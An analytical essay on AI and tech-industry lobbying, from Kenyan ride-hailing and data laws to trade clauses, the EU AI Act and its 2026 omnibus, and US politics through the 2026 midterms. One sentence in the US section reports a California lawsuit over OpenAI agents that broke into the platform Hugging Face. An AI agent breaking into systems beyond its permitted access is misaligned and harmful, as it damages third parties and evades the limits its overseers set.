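The evidence of lobbying is better for a Kenyan rule on ride-hailing. The transport regulator drafted a 15% cap on the commission that companies could charge drivers, when Uber charged 25% and Bolt 20%. According to SOMO, letters published by the Kenyan parliament show that the two companies opposed the cap together and warned that it would deter foreign investment. The final regulations, issued in 2022, set the cap at 18%.

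The companies, their arguments and the change to the commission cap are all on record. The result was a partial defeat for Uber, because the final cap of 18% was higher than the 15% in the draft but lower than the 25% it was charging. Uber challenged the regulations in court, withdrew the case after drivers went on strike, and said that it would comply. In November 2025 a transport workers' union accused both companies of still charging more than 18%. The episode supports the idea that technology companies bargain over local law, although the rule concerns the commission charged to drivers rather than AI.

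Elsewhere, the evidence shows that companies have access to officials. Arun watched Facebook's public policy team in Delhi grow. Its head had come from a leading Indian law firm and already knew judges and ministers. In Kenya, Otieno and colleagues counted at least twelve meetings, agreements and collaborations since 2023 between the government and companies such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon, TikTok and Starlink. In one, Amazon's cloud business agreed with the developers of Konza, a planned technology city, to promote cloud computing in public institutions. Amazon said the agreement involved no financial commitments. Such contacts give companies opportunities to influence officials, but neither the Kenyan nor the Delhi evidence shows that a particular law changed as a result.

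### European pressure and users' gains

ITIF argues that poorer countries have more to fear from the EU. Its main Kenyan example is the 2019 data protection law, which borrowed heavily from the GDPR although the African Union already had its own data protection convention. The EU supported the Kenyan bill and later praised it as a model, but has not granted Kenya an adequacy decision. Of the 16 such decisions in force, ITIF counts only two for countries in the Global South, Argentina and Uruguay.

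ITIF's figures on the cost are weaker. It cites a study in which restrictions on data flows reduced South Africa's gross output by 9.1% between 2013 and 2018, but the GDPR took effect only in 2018, so it can hardly have caused that loss. ITIF does have a good case about influence. In Kenya, European pressure helped produce a law now in force, while the outsourcing industry's request has produced a bill of uncertain status.

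Arun can reply that a country may face both pressures at once. No European rule required Kenya to reconsider who is liable for outsourced workers. ITIF also argues that GDPR-style rules entrench Western companies against local competitors, so some European influence may serve the companies she worries about. Arun and ITIF disagree most about the remedy. ITIF wants flexible rules suited to each country and regional cooperation, whereas Arun would expect companies to exploit the differences between countries' rules.

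Payal Arora, a digital anthropologist at Utrecht University, objects to the pessimism of the wider debate. In D+C's *Why the Global South can’t afford tech pessimism*, she describes Afghan women who use chatbots for learning and company, and gay people who ask them questions they could not safely ask their families. She thinks a fallible AI tutor is better than none for children whose parents cannot help with homework or pay for tutoring. Her lab works with Google and Adobe, but she criticises the concentration of power in a few companies and says no meaningful mechanism holds them accountable.

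Arora's examples are compatible with Arun's claim about who shapes the law, since a product can help its users while its maker lobbies for weak regulation. But they bear on Arun's proposal to restrict the "algorithmic equivalent of DDT", because a ban could take a useful tool from people with few alternatives, and regulators would have to weigh that loss. Protecting data workers conflicts less with users' interests. Arora's support for these tools depends on safeguards for users, and labelling toxic text, as the Kenyan workers did for ChatGPT, helps build those safeguards. Paying those workers properly would make the tools somewhat more expensive to produce, but would not require taking the tools away from anyone.

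## Influence on treaties, the European Union and the United States (2023 to 2026)

Arun claims in the article's abstract that the AI industry influences treaties as well as domestic law and can overwhelm regulators that could at first resist it. Governments were still negotiating the EU AI Act and some of the treaties discussed here when she drafted the article, but she names none of them in the abstract. The evidence below comes from other writers unless credited to her. Events since January 2025 happened after she wrote the draft, so they can be used to test her predictions.

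### Digital trade agreements

A trade agreement can limit AI regulation before a legislature has considered it. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, has two such clauses. One bars governments from demanding a company's source code, or an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition of selling the software. The other bars them from restricting cross-border transfers of business data, unless the restriction serves a legitimate public aim and goes no further than necessary.

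The source-code clause still lets regulators demand code for a specific investigation, so regulators can act once they suspect harm. But a law requiring all developers of hiring software to submit their code before sale would probably breach the clause. Under the data clause, a government that wants to keep health records in the country must be ready to persuade a trade panel that the restriction is necessary.

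American technology companies and their trade associations lobbied for such clauses. *Big Tech's Big Con* (2023), a report from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, used emails between trade officials and large companies to argue that the companies had privileged access to the officials drafting the rules. A group of World Trade Organization (WTO) members was also considering similar provisions in negotiations on e-commerce rules. In *Digital Disintegration*, Weymouth (2025) argues that most WTO rules on the digital economy strengthen the leading AI companies instead of constraining them, and that the exceptions for privacy and security remain contested.

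In October 2023 the United States withdrew its support for the WTO proposals on data flows and source code. Weymouth attributes the change to growing doubts about international rules that limit "policy space" at home. Business groups protested, but the text negotiators published in July 2024 had no binding rules on either subject. American trade policy had reflected the companies' preferred position for years, until officials wanted room to regulate. The clauses in the North American agreement still bind all three governments, so a treaty can preserve the companies' influence after a government that signed it has changed its position.

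### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted a convention on AI in May 2024. Under Article 3, a state that joins must apply the convention to public authorities and to private actors working for them. For all other companies, the state must "address risks and impacts", but it can choose between applying the convention's obligations and taking "other appropriate measures". The convention sets no clear minimum for what those measures must achieve.

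The wording is a compromise. During the talks, Euractiv reported that the United States, an observer, wanted the convention to cover the private sector only where a state opted in, while the European Commission wanted companies covered. The United States had also persuaded the negotiators to draft the text in meetings that excluded civil society groups.

The outcome suits AI companies, and the United States, which pushed hardest for it, is home to most of the largest ones. But the reporting documents demands from the government, not from companies. The Senate seldom ratifies human rights treaties and Congress had passed no general law on private AI, so American negotiators had their own reasons to resist. The convention is therefore weaker evidence for Arun's argument than the trade clauses, which companies openly campaigned for.

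### What companies asked for in the AI Act

The evidence is better for the EU AI Act, because companies put their requests in writing. In September 2022 OpenAI was resisting proposals that could have made general-purpose systems high-risk by default. It told EU officials in a document that its GPT-3 model was not itself high-risk, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. Perrigo published the document in *Time* in June 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was publicly calling for regulation.

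The final Act does not classify them that way, so OpenAI avoided the duties attached to that classification. But the Council and Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Developers, including OpenAI, must document their models, publish a summary of the training content and adopt a copyright policy. Those with the most powerful models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents.

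In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead of binding rules for these models. The French developer Mistral had lobbied for lighter treatment. The binding rules survived, though some were eased for open models.

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) compares two requests Google made in 2021 with the final text of the EU's AI Act. Google wanted open-source software left out, and the Act exempts open-source AI systems unless they are high-risk, banned or subject to transparency duties. Google also wanted priority for privacy-enhancing technologies, which can keep a developer from seeing the data it trains on. It argued that a company using them could not prove that its datasets met the Act's requirements or give regulators direct access to the data. The Act does not explicitly exempt these technologies, although its duty to summarise training data takes trade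 secrets into account.

Several large companies had objected to the clause on error-free training data, which now requires data to be free of errors only "to the best extent possible". The companies won narrower wording and a useful open-source exemption, but failed to stop the law. They may not be solely responsible for these changes, since independent programmers also wanted the exemption and no developer could have guaranteed data without errors.

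### Safety as an argument against regulation

Arun also claims that companies influence the terms of debate. Yew and Judge study this kind of influence using a distinction that the legal scholar Tim Wu drew in 2003. A company can reduce the burden of law by avoiding it, as file-sharing services did when they designed software to get around copyright law, or by changing it, usually through lobbying. Yew and Judge apply this distinction to six AI technologies and practices. They use company blog posts, consultation responses and safety policies to compare each one's public justification with its possible effect on regulation.

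They classify encryption, decentralised training and synthetic data as means of avoidance. In federated learning, for example, users' own devices do part of the training and send back only changes to the model. The company can say that this protects privacy and argue that it never collected the data as privacy law defines collection. In 2018 Google and MasterCard used encryption to match online advertisements with purchases in shops while telling the public that personal information stayed hidden.

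Open-source releases, safety evaluations and alignment techniques can change the law. Companies present evaluations as rigorous enough to support voluntary commitments to apply safeguards once a model reaches a certain capability, but they also describe the science as too young for detailed legislation. Anthropic told California lawmakers in 2024 that this was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". In alignment work, companies emphasise methods in which one AI system supervises another. Yew and Judge argue that this emphasis draws attention away from the people who label and check data. Arun similarly complains that policy debates seldom cover labour.

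Yew and Judge do not claim that the technologies fail to protect people or that companies promote them in bad faith. They collect examples and do not measure how often regulators accept the argument. The argument may also be correct, since a law that fixed a poor test in place would not protect people.

Companies used the language of safety differently in the debate over the California bill, SB 1047. Anthropic asked for amendments, obtained several and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, observes in *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* that within fifteen months Altman went from calling regulation "essential" to lobbying against a minor safety provision. AI Now also argues that talk of existential risk has often displaced action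 on existing harms.

### The European retreat

The first clear European reversal after Arun's draft concerned liability. In 2022 the Commission had proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people who sued over harm from AI. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault caused a system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament responsible for the proposal, blamed industry lobbying.

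On 10 November 2025, Arun posted that she had foreseen strong jurisdictions being overpowered. She linked to her article but did not name an event. Three days earlier, the *Financial Times* had reported that the European Commission was preparing to weaken the AI Act after pressure from large technology companies and the American government. This report most likely prompted her post, although Arun did not confirm it.

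The European Commission published its *Digital Omnibus on AI* proposal (2025) on 19 November. It would have postponed the high-risk rules until technical standards were ready, but no later than a final deadline. MEPs wanted fixed dates instead and adopted their position in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Support was lower in the final vote on 16 June, with 423 in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The law took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply.

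The main changes in the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) are these:

| Subject | AI Act of 2024 | After the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and education | Rules apply from 2 August 2026 | Rules apply from 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Rules apply from 2 August 2027 | Rules apply from 2 August 2028 |
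| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | Due by 2 August 2026 | Due by 2 December 2026 |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Companies must take measures to support it |
| AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |
| Supervision by the Commission's AI Office | Systems whose provider also made the underlying model | Also systems from the same corporate group, and AI in very large platforms and search engines |

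The law also narrows the definition of a safety component, which determines whether AI in some products is high-risk. It moves machinery out of the Act's direct requirements.

The delay gives companies sixteen more months to sell hiring and education software that may never have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems. A system already on the market when those requirements take effect is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

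But the omnibus did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025 and matter most to companies like OpenAI and Google. It also gave the AI Office power to inspect premises and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. The regulator would probably not have gained these powers if the industry had overwhelmed it. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the AI Act overregulates, complains that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and that the EU has only given itself more time.

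A separate omnibus on data protection could help the largest companies more. EU governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the omnibus would open personal data to AI training and weaken privacy protection. Companies that already hold data on hundreds of millions of people would gain the most. The omnibus is not yet law because the Council still needs Parliament's agreement.

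### Why Europe changed course

The official explanation for delaying the high-risk rules is that the standards were late. The Commission requested them in May 2023, and the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard appeared only in October 2026, according to European Parliament Research. Without standards, companies would have had to comply with general requirements and guess what regulators would accept. The late standards explain the postponement well, but they don't explain the softer duty to train staff or the Council's position on personal data.

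Europe's worry about its economy explains more. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on competitiveness found that the EU relied on other countries for 80% of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Transatlantic Tech Partnership*. In July 2025 more than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, publicly asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. The Commission refused, but proposed a delay four months later. This corporate influence did not come mainly from Silicon Valley, and Arun's theory barely covers European companies that want weaker rules so they can catch up with American ones.

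Bradford gives American pressure a larger role. In The Signal's *'Dependencies have become liabilities'* (2026), she says that American technology companies used to lobby and litigate against EU rules but eventually complied, and that they have now enlisted the White House because they realised they could not change the rules alone. In 2025 Donald Trump warned Europe to respect American technology companies or face consequences. His trade representative threatened countermeasures, and the State Department imposed visa sanctions on five Europeans, including former commissioner Thierry Breton. In an interview with the consultancy Sogeti, Bradford said that Europe's regulatory leadership had passed its peak, and also blamed a growing belief within Europe that it had regulated too much.

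In her account, which combines the two theories, companies choose the target, as Arun would expect, but need a government's tariffs and sanctions to reach it. However, American threats focused largely on Europe's platform and competition laws, which the EU kept enforcing. In 2025 it fined Apple and Meta a combined €700 million, Google €2.95 billion and X €120 million. The EU did make concessions on AI, but the largest concerned rules that European manufacturers also wanted delayed.

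American pressure can also backfire. Burwell and Propp, in *Digital sovereignty*, find that American hostility has so far sped up Europe's efforts to end its dependence on Silicon Valley. Farrell, in *The Brewing Transatlantic Tech War*, warns that companies close to Trump could lose access to the European market.

Weymouth argues that governments are reorganising the digital economy because they depend on a few companies for chips, computing power and models. Nvidia, for example, supplies 92% of the graphics processors in data centres. In response, governments restrict exports, ban platforms or form "techno-blocs", which are alliances of governments and companies. Since October 2022, American export controls have limited what Nvidia can sell to China, which is hard to explain if companies simply direct policy.

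The alliances are more ambiguous. The United Arab Emirates gained access to leading Nvidia chips by accepting American security standards and offering money and cheap energy. Washington gained some control over how the Emirates use the technology, and Nvidia gained a customer. Weymouth's evidence shows that states can act against private power, but often do so by making companies their partners.

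### The United States and the next election

American policy after January 2025 seems at first to confirm Arun's warning that strong states are "one election away from vulnerability". On his first day in office, Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety. The EU's security research institute, EUISS (2025), reported that technology companies had an "unprecedented closeness" to the new administration and that many of their leaders saw Trump as an ally against regulation that hindered their global business.

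Congress resisted part of this programme. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. The companies later disagreed with him, at least in public. According to a press list from the AI Now Institute, CNBC reported in September 2026 that Trump's opposition to AI rules was undercutting the industry's calls for a slowdown. If the government is more permissive than the companies ask it to be, it must have motives of its own.

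State governments sued OpenAI without waiting for Congress to act. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight other states followed in October, Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, especially for children. California sued in November over OpenAI agents that had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. These cases rely largely on existing laws, so companies cannot stop them just by blocking new AI statutes. They are also hard to treat as one party's campaign, because Florida's leaders are Republican.

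The Federal Trade Commission, an agency under the same president, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News, and later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. None of these suits or inquiries has yet forced a company to change its products, but they show that some regulators remained active despite the president's deregulation.

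In the November midterms, Democrats won both houses of Congress. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), the industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups favouring AI safety did well, but AI decided few votes outside some local races. The result is therefore better evidence that industry money failed than that voters demanded regulation.

AI policy is therefore "one election away" from changing in either direction, but not equally fast. Trump revoked Biden's order in a day. The new Congress takes office in January 2027 and will need his signature, or a two-thirds majority in each house, to enact a law. Companies can use the delay to approach the winners. According to NPR and TechCrunch headlines on AI Now's list, the data company Palantir had hired a former Democratic senator within a week of the vote, and OpenAI was already trying to influence the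 2028 election.
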